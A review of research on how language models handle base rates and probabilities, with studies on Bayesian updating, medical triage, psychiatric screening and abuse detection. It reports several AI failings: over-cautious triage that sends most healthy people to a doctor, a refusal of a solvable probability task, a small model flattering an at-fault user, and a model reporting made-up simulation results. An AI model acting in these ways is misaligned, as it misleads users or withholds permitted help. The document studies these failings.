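Other recent batteries test many biases at once and provide little evidence about base rate neglect in particular. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes base rate neglect but reports only an average for a whole family of judgement biases, which also includes anchoring on an irrelevant number and sticking with a failing investment. The trigger for a bias moved answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5. Any of the biases in the family could have produced most of that movement.

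In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rational answer to all ten questions about beliefs, while the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. The scores show that larger and newer models reason better about probability in general. But the totals don't show how much of the gain came from using base rates, because the questions cover several errors, including overconfidence and the expectation that a trend will continue.

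### Evidence that arrives in pieces

The puzzles so far give all the evidence at once, but a user is more likely to mention the grey car first, the man at the gym a few messages later, and an unsigned note the next day. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models revise their estimates as evidence arrives. The models are from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, have 3 billion to 70 billion parameters, and are no longer current.

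In the first of three tasks, estimation, the model sees 100 flips of a coin that may be biased. After each flip, it estimates the probability that the next will be heads. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the correct answer is (1 + heads so far) ÷ (2 + flips so far). After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, it is 16 ÷ 22, or 73%. All the models' estimates tended to move in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%.

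The second task, prediction, adds a hidden cause. The model gets descriptions of four types of film viewer and 50 ratings from one person, and has to infer the person's type and predict how they would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with the exact Bayesian ones on a scale from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Distance from the Bayesian answer | Llama 3B | Llama 70B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 32B |
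|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of viewer | 61.4 | 45.4 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| Rating of the new film | 28.1 | 53.0 | 36.7 | 65.7 |

Larger models were better at identifying a person's type, but their probabilities for the new rating were further from the correct ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average ratings, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. Every model had this limitation, so it does not explain why the larger ones predicted worse.

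In the third task, the model gets its evidence from a person who may exaggerate or play things down. One version used 100 medical cases, with a simulated patient who was accurate, anxious, dismissive or convinced of a particular diagnosis. A report of the "worst pain ever" is weaker evidence of an emergency when it comes from someone who describes every pain that way. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the patient's true reporting style a probability of about 80%, but they did not reliably use this when judging urgency.

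Even when patients gave accurate information, the models misjudged 54% to 95% of the "urgent" cases, often by calling them emergencies. The test used equal numbers of cases at each of four levels of urgency, so a quarter were emergencies. If the models made the same errors where emergencies are rarer, a larger share of the cases they called emergencies would be false alarms.

The other version used 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models were less inclined to blame the writer when they talked with a simulated version of that person than when they only read the same facts. The largest models had reduced this bias by the last turn, while smaller ones tended to keep it. When a user whom the forum had judged to be at fault was apologising, one small model told them they had done nothing wrong. This resembles sycophancy,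 a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant that hears about a user's partner or neighbour is in a similar position, because it has only the user's account.

Samanta and colleagues read the models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. The models therefore had no chance to work through the problem first, which probably matters a great deal. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested five models without reasoning, then retested three of them with reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

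Filbry and colleagues used two games. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal and gives a probability for each candidate. No reference source gives the probability of a "yes" for every animal and every question, so they tested the model's consistency by comparing its final probabilities with those implied by its own answers during the game. In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify one of eight invented proteins using six invented experiments. The prompt gives a prior for each protein and all the probabilities that the calculation needs. Because the proteins do not exist, the model can't have memorised the answer.

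Without reasoning, all five models failed at both games, ending with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an exact Bayesian player. The three models that used reasoning came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of ProteinWorld, and the best of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, matched the Bayesian player throughout. The models' remaining errors were arithmetic slips. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's probabilities stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

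A harder version of ProteinWorld has no exact formula, so the player has to estimate the probabilities by running a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it had no way to run one and sometimes reported made-up results. When Filbry and colleagues let it write and run Python code, it produced a working simulation and matched the Bayesian player. They tried this with only one model.

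Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models' probabilities obey basic rules, such as that the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. If someone gives one outcome a 60% chance and the only alternative 50%, a bookmaker can offer bets that the person will accept but that together are certain to lose money. When the researchers asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct such bets from the answers in more than half of the scenarios for almost every model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, this fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4. A user who asks about the grey car in two separate chats may therefore get two probabilities that cannot both be right, even from a model that is consistent within each chat.

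*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions covering six biases, such as anchoring and framing, but not base rate neglect. The reasoning models were no less biased than closely matched models without reasoning, and bias did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer. Some models reasoned very little. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (fragments of words) on average, whether the limit was about 1,000 or 8,000. ProteinWorld had a formula that the models knew to look for, whereas Kraishan's decisions involved nothing obvious to calculate.

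### Reluctance to use group statistics

Some base rates describe groups of people, and a model may have been trained to be wary of those. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Vitali and Banaji, 2026), GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to supply the base rates themselves. They were told that a man and a woman work at the same hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Each model first estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, typically about 67% for Claude and 73% for GPT-4o. After being told that one of the two had recently performed surgery, it gave a second estimate. It also estimated what share of doctors and of nurses perform surgery, so Vitali and Banaji could calculate what its second estimate should have been.

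Both models' answers came close to Bayes' rule. In at least 99% of sessions, however, they estimated that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery, while people tended to allow that a few do. Given the models' estimate, anyone who had operated was certainly the doctor, whatever the prior. This part of the study therefore shows that the models could apply a rule consistently, but it gives little information about how they weigh a base rate against uncertain evidence.

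The order of the questions also changed the answers. Claude answered 100% in all 210 sessions when it had already stated how many nurses perform surgery, but its median answer was 95% when it had to judge first. GPT-4o's answers shifted too, and both models shifted more than people did. Neither order gave the models extra information, but their own estimates had more effect once they had written them down.

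In a second study, the models worked through a similar problem about pilots and flight attendants. After some unrelated questions, they read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery, and about a "Person X" who said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were between 3 and 4. GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1, the lowest possible. In a pilot version with imaginary money, Claude typically gave nothing to Person X and 15 cents to someone who said the man and woman were equally likely to be doctors.

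Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because the models had just used the same kind of reasoning themselves. The charge is open to dispute in the surgery case, because if nurses never operate, as the models believed, then a man and a woman who have both operated are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong. The charge is more convincing in another pilot study, where Person X said that a man who had poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who had poured concrete. Many people pour concrete in their own gardens, so having done it does not prove that someone is a construction worker, and the base rate should count. Both models still rated Person X well below the midpoint, whereas people's ratings in this case were not significantly negative.

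The results suggest that a model can use a group statistic when asked for a number but object to the same statistic when someone states it as an opinion about a person. Training may encourage this. One test in the battery by Huang and colleagues describes ambiguous situations involving people from different social groups, and the correct answer is always "cannot be determined". This is a sensible way to discourage stereotyping, but a model that generalized too broadly from it would avoid giving any probabilities about people.

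A recent model appears to avoid some probability judgments. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) describes a task about urns and coloured chips in which the prompt describes a person who reports the colour of a chip. The model is given the contents of the urns and can calculate an answer. In ten direct trials in which the person was a Black male professor, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused nine times and returned a truncated fragment once. The study also counts an answer of exactly 50% as declining to judge. Tests of personal danger could usefully do the same, since "it could go either way" may be an estimate or a way of avoiding one.

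Rates of personal danger, such as stalking, also differ by age and sex. A model that tends not to distinguish between groups might use the same prior for everyone. But the studies of this tendency concern occupations and chips, and it is uncertain whether it extends to a user's own age and sex, which the user has usually provided to get a better answer.

### What models mean by "unlikely"

An assistant that has estimated a danger correctly still has to express it, usually in words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn eleven expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people.

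The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the others. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among models and 37 among people. The models' numbers seemed to exceed people's by slightly more for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones, but the difference was only about 2 points and may be due to chance.

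So if a model writes that it is possible the man is following her, the woman may understand a smaller risk than the model would assign to that word. She may also read it quite differently, because some people take "possible" to mean almost never and others take it to mean about half the time. Petridis and colleagues tested the words on their own, and context could shift their meanings further. They cite an earlier study by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they judged the attached statement to be true.

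The words are least precise for rare dangers. None of the eleven expressions falls between "impossible" and "very unlikely". An assistant limited to this list would probably describe both a 1% risk and a 7.5% risk as very unlikely, although only the second is above the 2% threshold at which it becomes worth noting down a number plate.

### Stories without numbers

In the last of their three experiments, which is modeled on the Tom W. problem, Li and Rui left the base rate out of the prompt and asked for it separately. They questioned five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, about Adam, a graduate student in either agricultural and veterinary science, business administration or computer science. Their description made Adam sound like a typical student of agricultural and veterinary science, the smallest of the three fields. The models estimated that business administration had 4 to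 10 times as many students as that field, and that computer science had 4 to 7 times as many.

The models' probabilities correlated strongly with ratings of how similar Adam was to students in each field. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.98, depending on the model and the method, much like the 0.97 for human rankings in the original Tom W. study. The probabilities correlated negatively with the base rates, at between −0.84 and −0.95.

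The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, because the description was meant to match the rarest field. The correlation would be justified if the description were strong enough evidence. If business students are ten times as common as agricultural and veterinary students, a description that fits more than ten times as large a share of the agricultural and veterinary students makes their field the better guess. Li and Rui anticipated this objection and asked the models how often such a description would fit students inside and outside each field. The answers implied likelihood ratios close to 1, which would make the description almost worthless as evidence. The experiment is therefore convincing evidence that the models' estimates contradicted one another, but weaker evidence that they were wrong about Adam, because their answers about the description may have been mistaken.

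Another result bears more directly on personal danger. After three increasingly explicit prompts had failed, a fourth made GPT-4o work through Bayes' rule step by step. When asked separately, GPT-4o had put the share of students in agricultural and veterinary science at between 2% and 4%, but in the calculation about Adam it used figures between 10% and 30%. The model could give a roughly correct rate and was now using a rate in its calculation, but the description of Adam seems to have distorted the number it produced.

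An error of this size in the prior would make the answer wrong even if the calculation were correct. Evidence as strong as the grey car, which has a likelihood ratio of 8, raises a prior of 3% to 20% and a prior of 20% to 67%. A user who saw the working would see that Bayes' rule had been applied correctly and might trust the answer more as a result.

Tests with unstated base rates seem to be rare. Those by Talboy and Fuller and by Li and Rui both used models that developers have long since replaced, and there appear to be no comparable published results for the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may do better, since they are far better at related skills and many of them now reason before answering without being told to. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) describes an automated grader that could measure part of this. It picks out every base rate in a model's reasoning that the prompt did not supply.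 Counting these would show whether a model's reasoning includes base rates of its own, but the count would still have to be compared with the final answer to show whether they made a difference.

Success on textbook problems shows that a model can do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer about the grey car need not come from inability. It is weaker evidence that the model will do the arithmetic when asked about the car. Li and Rui suggest that models learn from many worked exercises to recognise a probability problem by its form and then follow the usual steps. A hit rate, a false-positive rate and a request for a percentage are strong cues that a text is such a problem. A woman's account of three frightening evenings contains none of these cues, and it resembles many texts in which the natural reply is sympathy or a warning.

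A researcher could adapt Kahneman and Tversky's test about Jack to her case by giving a model the same story twice, changing only what it says about the woman's age, and asking each time for the chance that she is being stalked. The prompt would not need to include any statistics. In England and Wales, the rates are 10.5% for the youngest women and 4.0% for women overall, so the odds for a 19-year-old should be about 2.8 times the odds for a woman whose age is not given, if the car is equally strong evidence of stalking at any age.

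## Medical diagnosis and triage studies

Medicine is the closest well-measured parallel to questions about personal danger. Patients describe worrying symptoms that usually have a harmless explanation, and doctors can often establish later who had the disease. It is much harder to establish whether a suspected stalker was one. In medicine, researchers can therefore check a model's estimate against a known range of probabilities.

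The harms of error are also better known. A missed emergency can kill, and needless visits crowd out other patients. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) cites an estimate that misdirected use of health services costs more than four billion dollars a year. Many people already ask chatbots whether to seek care. In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those said a major reason was to decide whether to see a professional.

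### Estimates before and after a test

Doctors call the prior the pre-test probability and the posterior the post-test probability. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* (Rodman, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with 553 clinicians who had answered the same five cases in a national survey. The study used the model's median estimate from 100 runs of each case. *Superhuman performance of a large language model* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on the same cases. The table shows the median estimates for four of them.

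| Case | Reference | Clinicians | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 80% | 72% | 70% |
| After a positive result | 46–65% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 5% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| After a positive result | 3–9% | 50% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| Poor blood supply to the heart, before the test | 1–4.4% | 10% | 2.5% | 5% |
| After a positive result | 2–11% | 70% | 69% | 11% |
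| Urinary infection, before the test | 0–1% | 20% | 26% | 15% |
| After a positive result | 0–8.3% | 80% | 90% | 90% |

In the pneumonia case, both models' estimates were wrong even before they were given a test result. The reference figures imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of pneumonia by about 2.6, while GPT-4's estimates multiplied them by about 7. But even with the reference multiplier, GPT-4's initial estimate of 72% would have risen to 87%.

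The heart case looks more like classic base rate neglect. GPT-4's pre-test estimate was within the reference range, and the positive result should have roughly doubled it, since the reference figures imply a likelihood ratio between 2 and 2.7. Instead, the estimate rose to 69%. Someone who ignored the prior and started from even odds would reach 67% to 73% with the same evidence, a range that includes both GPT-4's estimate and the clinicians' median of 70%. Neglect would produce this match, though it could be a coincidence. The later model's estimates rose from 5% to 11%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2.3.

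GPT-4 may have succeeded on breast cancer by remembering the answer instead of working it out. It gave a probability of 7.8% after a positive test, which is also the answer to the mammography problem, where the base rate is 1%. But GPT-4 had put the probability before the test at 1.4%, which would give 10.6% with the other figures from that problem.

In the urinary case, the question described the patient as having a urinary tract infection, but some clinicians noticed that the details fitted harmless bacteria in the urine without symptoms. According to Rodman and colleagues, GPT-4 probably took the label as correct, and o1-preview gave the same 90% after a positive test.

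The fifth case was purely an exercise in probability. GPT-4 gave the correct answer of 2%, while the clinicians' median was 95%, so the model could do the arithmetic that it had apparently not applied to the heart patient. After a negative result, it was also closer than the clinicians to the correct probability in all five cases, and its large errors came after alarming evidence.

A model can be good at naming a disease without being good at judging how likely it is. Brodeur and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o1 on 79 real emergency patients, using only what was known on arrival. o1 named the right diagnosis or a very close one for 66% of them, compared with 54% and 48% for two experienced physicians. No one appears to have published a repeat of the probability cases with the leading models of late 2026.

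*Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score* (Heston and Hwang, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could apply that score, a standard rule for estimating the pre-test probability of a blood clot in the lungs. The rule gives points for eight findings, such as 3 for an earlier clot and 5 for a heart rate of 95 or more. A total of 3 or less means low risk, and 11 or more means high risk. When the researchers listed the findings without naming the rule and asked how much each should count, Claude gave the exact published points all 20 times.

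They then asked Claude to classify all 384 possible patients as low, intermediate or high risk, again without naming the rule. Its answers matched the rule for 63% of patients when the prompt listed only the findings that were present and said that all others were absent. Agreement fell to 42% when the prompt listed every finding as present or absent, although the information was the same. With this second wording, Claude classified 24% of the high-risk patients as low risk.

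Claude usually chose the right method. Of the answers that showed any reasoning, 91% named a Geneva score. But with the longer wording, almost half the totals stated in those answers were wrong. Most answers showed no working because the prompt asked for a single word, and more room to reason might have helped. The study had no patient outcomes, so it measures agreement with the rule, not accuracy. When Claude disagreed with the rule, it nearly always rated the risk lower, so a model that misuses a prior does not always exaggerate the danger.

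### The next word and the patient's risk

A language model's next-word probabilities describe how a text is likely to continue, not how likely a patient is to have a disease. If "pneumonia" has a 40% chance of following "The patient has", the patient's chance of having pneumonia may be different. The 40% depends on the wording of the prompt, and the probability of a single diagnosis may be split between synonyms such as "heart failure" and "CHF". These probabilities also reflect the skew in training text, where published cases rarely end with the patient having nothing much wrong.

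In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on the records of 660 hospital patients. Physicians who reviewed the charts found sepsis in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%. The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into text and gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 70B. They asked whether the patient had the condition, with A for yes and B for no, and recorded the probability the models assigned to each letter. Separately, they asked the models to state a percentage.

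Neither method did much better than guessing. The researchers scored each by how often a patient with the condition received a higher probability than a patient without it, so guessing would score 50%. The letter probabilities scored 49.9% on average and the stated percentages 50.9%. The letter probabilities for "yes" were always between 32% and 34%, so the models gave every patient roughly a one-in-three chance. That is about 10 points too low for sepsis and 22 points too high for heart failure. For a danger with a base rate of 1%, the same answer would be about 33 times too high.

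The models' internal representations of the records contained enough information that a conventional classifier Gao and colleagues trained on them predicted sepsis almost as well as one trained on the raw data. These classifiers had the advantage of learning from patients whose diagnoses were known. Both language models are old and much weaker than current ones, so current models' stated percentages may not fail in the same way. But in any language model, the probability of a word is different from the probability of a disease.

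*Counting Clues* (2025) tests a simple program that ranks diagnoses only by how often each one appears near the patient's symptoms in large collections of training text. On one set of diagnosis questions, it answered 52.7% correctly, compared with 54.9% for OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model. A program can therefore get a similar exam score without data on how many patients have each disease, though this does not prove that the language model works by counting words.

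### Telling the model where the patients come from

A prompt can change the prior without giving a number. In *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance*, Fukushima, Kurokawa and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 322 cases from a quiz for radiologists and asked for its three most likely diagnoses. With no context, these included the correct diagnosis in 64.9% of cases. The figure rose to 70.2% when the prompt included the information that these were quiz cases, in which rare diseases and unusual presentations were more likely. It fell to 59.9% when the prompt instead had Claude act as a family doctor seeing a patient in a clinic.

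The drop is a sign of good reasoning, because Claude adjusted to the reference class the prompt supplied, even though it was the wrong one. One patient had a glomus tumour, which is very rare in the breast. Claude ranked it first without context, but in the imagined clinic it instead listed breast cancer and two growths that are more common. Those would have been better guesses in a real clinic.

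The study does not show whether Claude adjusted by the right amount, because it recorded lists of diagnoses, not probabilities. The quiz prompt also nearly told Claude which answers to prefer.

A model can also favour common explanations too much. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, gave models the recorded symptoms of 2,000 real patients with genetic diseases and asked for a ranked list of diagnoses. The table shows how often the top-ranked diagnosis was correct.

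| Model | Diseases affecting at least 1 in 100,000 people | Rarer diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Almost half of these patients had one of the rarer diseases, so an assumption that suits a family doctor's clinic would fail badly here. But the collapse may also have happened because the models were trained on little text about these diseases, and the study does not report whether they wrongly chose more common ones. A simple program that matched symptoms against disease profiles got 25.6% of the rarer cases right, which suggests that the symptoms often contained enough information. However, some of the profiles drew on the same sources as the patient records, and under a stricter check that figure fell to 5.2%.

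The models' stated confidence was far too high for the rarer diseases. An assistant that confidently offers a common explanation for a rare danger could mislead users as much as one that raises a false alarm.

### The ChatGPT Health study

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Advice that is not urgent enough is under-triage, and advice that is too urgent is over-triage. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 short cases written by clinicians (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). The cases covered 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests.

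They ran every case under 16 conditions, for 960 responses in all. The conditions combined two races, two sexes, the presence or absence of an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and the presence or absence of a remark from someone else about how serious the symptoms were. Three physicians had set the correct advice in advance. For half the cases, they accepted only one level of urgency, and the results for these were:

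| Correct advice | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home and monitor | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies (52%) and over-triaged in 83 of its 128 responses for people who could safely stay at home (65%). It sent none of those people to the emergency department and advised most of them to book an appointment. The paper's abstract puts 35% and 48% next to the word "failures", but these are the shares of correct answers.

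The 52% comes from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In its explanations, ChatGPT Health mentioned the patient's rising carbon dioxide, a sign of failing breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it made no such errors in 128 responses.

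Remarks from friends or relatives affected the advice only in cases where the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. In those cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with a remark and 3.3% without one. Some remarks played the symptoms down ("My friend said it's nothing serious") and others raised a false alarm. Slightly more than half of all shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all responses that shifted after a remark stayed within the range the physicians accepted. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule one out.

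Irrelevant reassuring details had a more worrying effect in the case of a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis line banner in all 16 responses when the case included only his symptoms and history. The banner never appeared when the case also included normal blood test results, which don't measure suicide risk.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examine whether the test itself contributed to the 52%. They point out that the original prompt forced a choice between four letters and forbade clarifying questions. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases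 as ordinary messages, the rate was 50% with free answers and 21% when the models had to reply with a letter.

All the free answers that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as "within 24–48 hours". Many free answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further sign was present, and a real patient could have replied. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they cannot say how it would have done in conversation, but their results make it hard to treat the 52% as a general rate of missed emergencies.

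The study also recorded the models' advice but not their probability estimates. A model might send the asthma patient home because it underestimates the danger or because it sets the threshold for action too high. These errors would need different remedies, and readers can't tell from the letter alone which one occurred.

### Too cautious or not cautious enough

The main complaint about health advice from language models is that it is too cautious. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that models and ordinary people each recognised about two-thirds of emergencies. But the models recognised only 11% of the cases that needed no medical care, compared with 36% for ordinary people.

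The 2026 study by Kopka and colleagues is especially useful because its mix of cases reflects real demand. It used 45 descriptions that people had posted online when unsure whether to seek care. Only two were emergencies, 30 needed an ordinary appointment and 13 needed no care. The researchers gave each description to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times per version. The best version was right 74% of the time, and newer versions were no better overall than older ones.

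GPT-5.2 with reasoning made 217 errors in 450 answers, and in 216 of them its advice was too urgent. It correctly classified both emergencies every time, but the published counts imply that it also advised emergency care in at least 87 answers about non-emergencies, so the positive predictive value of its emergency advice was at most 19%. It recommended some form of medical care in almost every case that needed it and in 99% of those that did not. This gives its advice to seek care a likelihood ratio of about 1.01, so a user learns almost nothing from it about whether they need care.

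Guo, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such caution does harm, especially to people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder. If someone asks about a tiny risk and gets a list of symptoms to watch for, the reply can reinforce a habit of checking, and the person may seek tests that carry their own risks. Their own evidence is limited to 21 questions and three chatbots, but they also cite a study by Wong and colleagues of two AI search tools. When users worried about complications from a medical procedure, no more than 5% of the tools' replies mentioned that the complications were rare.

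Models also under-triage, which makes it hard to recommend less caution in all cases. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covers questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of 50 high-risk questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. On 10,030 emergency encounters, one of the systems in *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) under-triaged 67% of patients in the most urgent category, though nearly always by a single level. The same system over-triaged 66% of patients two levels below that category.

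Whether a model seems too cautious or not cautious enough depends partly on the cases in the test. Emergencies are rare among people who ask for advice online, so on a realistic mix of cases, most of a model's errors are false alarms. The same model will miss more emergencies on a test that includes many of them. Making a model more cautious in general reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both, it has to get better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases.

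Some caution is justified because a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless appointment, so action is warranted at probabilities well below 50%. But people do not always act on a warning. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* describes one tool for which 53% of the patients it classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours, though some may have had good reason not to.

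A model's stated confidence does little to help users decide which warnings to take seriously. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

### Psychiatric screening

Psychiatric diagnosis is more like judging abuse, because the evidence is mostly a person's own story. Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026), in *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, used interviews in which 555 people described recent stressful experiences, how they had coped and who had supported them. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. Five models read the transcripts of these interviews and answered yes or no for each disorder. The actual diagnoses came from a separate structured clinical interview with each person.

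The best accuracy figures look respectable until one compares them with the base rates:

| Disorder | Share of people with it | Best model's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 14.6% | 86% | 85.4% |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 22.5% | 81% | 77.5% |
| Anxiety disorder | 27.0% | 72% | 73.0% |

The models found some real cases, all of which would be missed by always answering "no", but they also raised so many false alarms that they were only slightly more accurate than that strategy.

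Zhu and colleagues then examined the explanations from one model, GPT-4.1 Mini, for cases it had missed. For anxiety and post-traumatic stress, the explanations often named clear symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, working normally or had supportive friends. Such mentions were associated with "no" answers, and descriptions of disrupted daily life with "yes" answers. Explanations do not reliably show how a model reached its answer, and the interview questions themselves invited people to talk about coping and support. Still, a model could plausibly make the same mistake with someone who describes a controlling partner and adds that she has a good job and close friends, even though neither makes the partner less controlling.

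### From symptoms to suspicions

Someone who asks about a stalker or an abusive partner has no equivalent of a blood test, so the cases without test results in the ChatGPT Health study are the better guide to such questions. Across the cases with one correct answer, ChatGPT Health was right 55% of the time with symptoms and history alone, and 78% with test results as well. For patients who could safely stay at home, adding test results cut over-triage from 95% to 34%. When one of these patients, who had a mild sore throat, had a negative strep test, ChatGPT Health always told him to stay at home. Without the test result, 13 of 16 responses told him to see a doctor.

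In the urinary infection case, a wrong label in the question led both models to accept a diagnosis that the details did not support. This suggests that models may also accept a user's label for a personal danger. If a user writes "my stalker has been outside again", a model may assume the man is a stalker without considering whether he is one. A model can also underestimate the danger when a woman describes frequent threats as "just arguments".

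Researchers also have no confirmed diagnosis to score the answer against. They can ask experts to judge written cases, but experts disagree even in medicine. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked a physician to review 15 difficult answers, the urgency level the physician chose fell within the official range for only six. Definitions of abuse vary more than definitions of asthma, so if a model disagreed with one panel, that would be weak evidence that the model was wrong.

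Consistency tests avoid this problem. Heston and Hwang compared pairs of patients in which one had all the other's risk factors and at least one more. In 2% to 3% of pairs, Claude put the patient with more risk factors in a lower category, an error under any reasonable scoring. The same check would work for stalking, since adding a threatening note to a woman's story should never lower a model's estimate of the danger.

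Models should treat reassurance more carefully in cases of suspected abuse than in medicine. A friend who calls a cough harmless may be mistaken but usually has no reason to mislead, while a controlling partner can mislead the user and talk them out of seeking help. If controlling partners say they are "just worried" as often as harmless partners do, a model should not lower its estimate of the danger when a user repeats that explanation.

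## Experiments on abuse, scam and stalking cases

Although no laboratory test can confirm that a partner is abusive or that a stranger is a stalker, researchers can change one detail of a story and see whether a model's answer changes, or give a model messages they know to be scams. Their experiments cover partner abuse and scams much better than stalking. Researchers have found both false alarms and missed dangers, sometimes in the same model.

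### One story, four couples

Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship advice forum, each about exactly two people, with a clear victim and perpetrator and both genders given. They changed the names, pronouns and gender labels to make four versions of each post, so that the same events happened between a woman and her male partner, a man and his female partner, two women, and two men. Four models judged all 1,900 versions. One question was whether the post described intimate partner violence, with yes, no and unclear as the possible answers. The table shows how often they answered yes.

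| Writer and partner | GPT | Grok 3 | Gemini 3 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman writing about a man | 16.2% | 19.7% | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| Man writing about a woman | 12.2% | 16.4% | 31.5% | 30.6% |
| Woman writing about a woman | 14.8% | 16.1% | 35.5% | 40.1% |
| Man writing about a man | 17.1% | 19.9% | 35.5% | 36.3% |

GPT and Grok flagged abuse in roughly 12–20% of the stories, Gemini in 31–36% and Llama in 30–40%. The GPT version is unclear because the paper calls it GPT-5o in one place and GPT-4o in another, and cites OpenAI's description of GPT-5.

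All four models read the same stories, so the differences between them must come from different thresholds for saying yes. A model could have a low threshold because it starts from a higher prior, treats insults or jealousy as stronger evidence, or rarely answers "unclear". It could also be using a broader definition of partner violence, since the prompt did not give one. The models agreed fairly well about physical behaviour, which each found in 2–6% of the stories. They disagreed much more about unhealthy emotional behaviour, which GPT and Grok found in 26–32% and Gemini in 44–49%.

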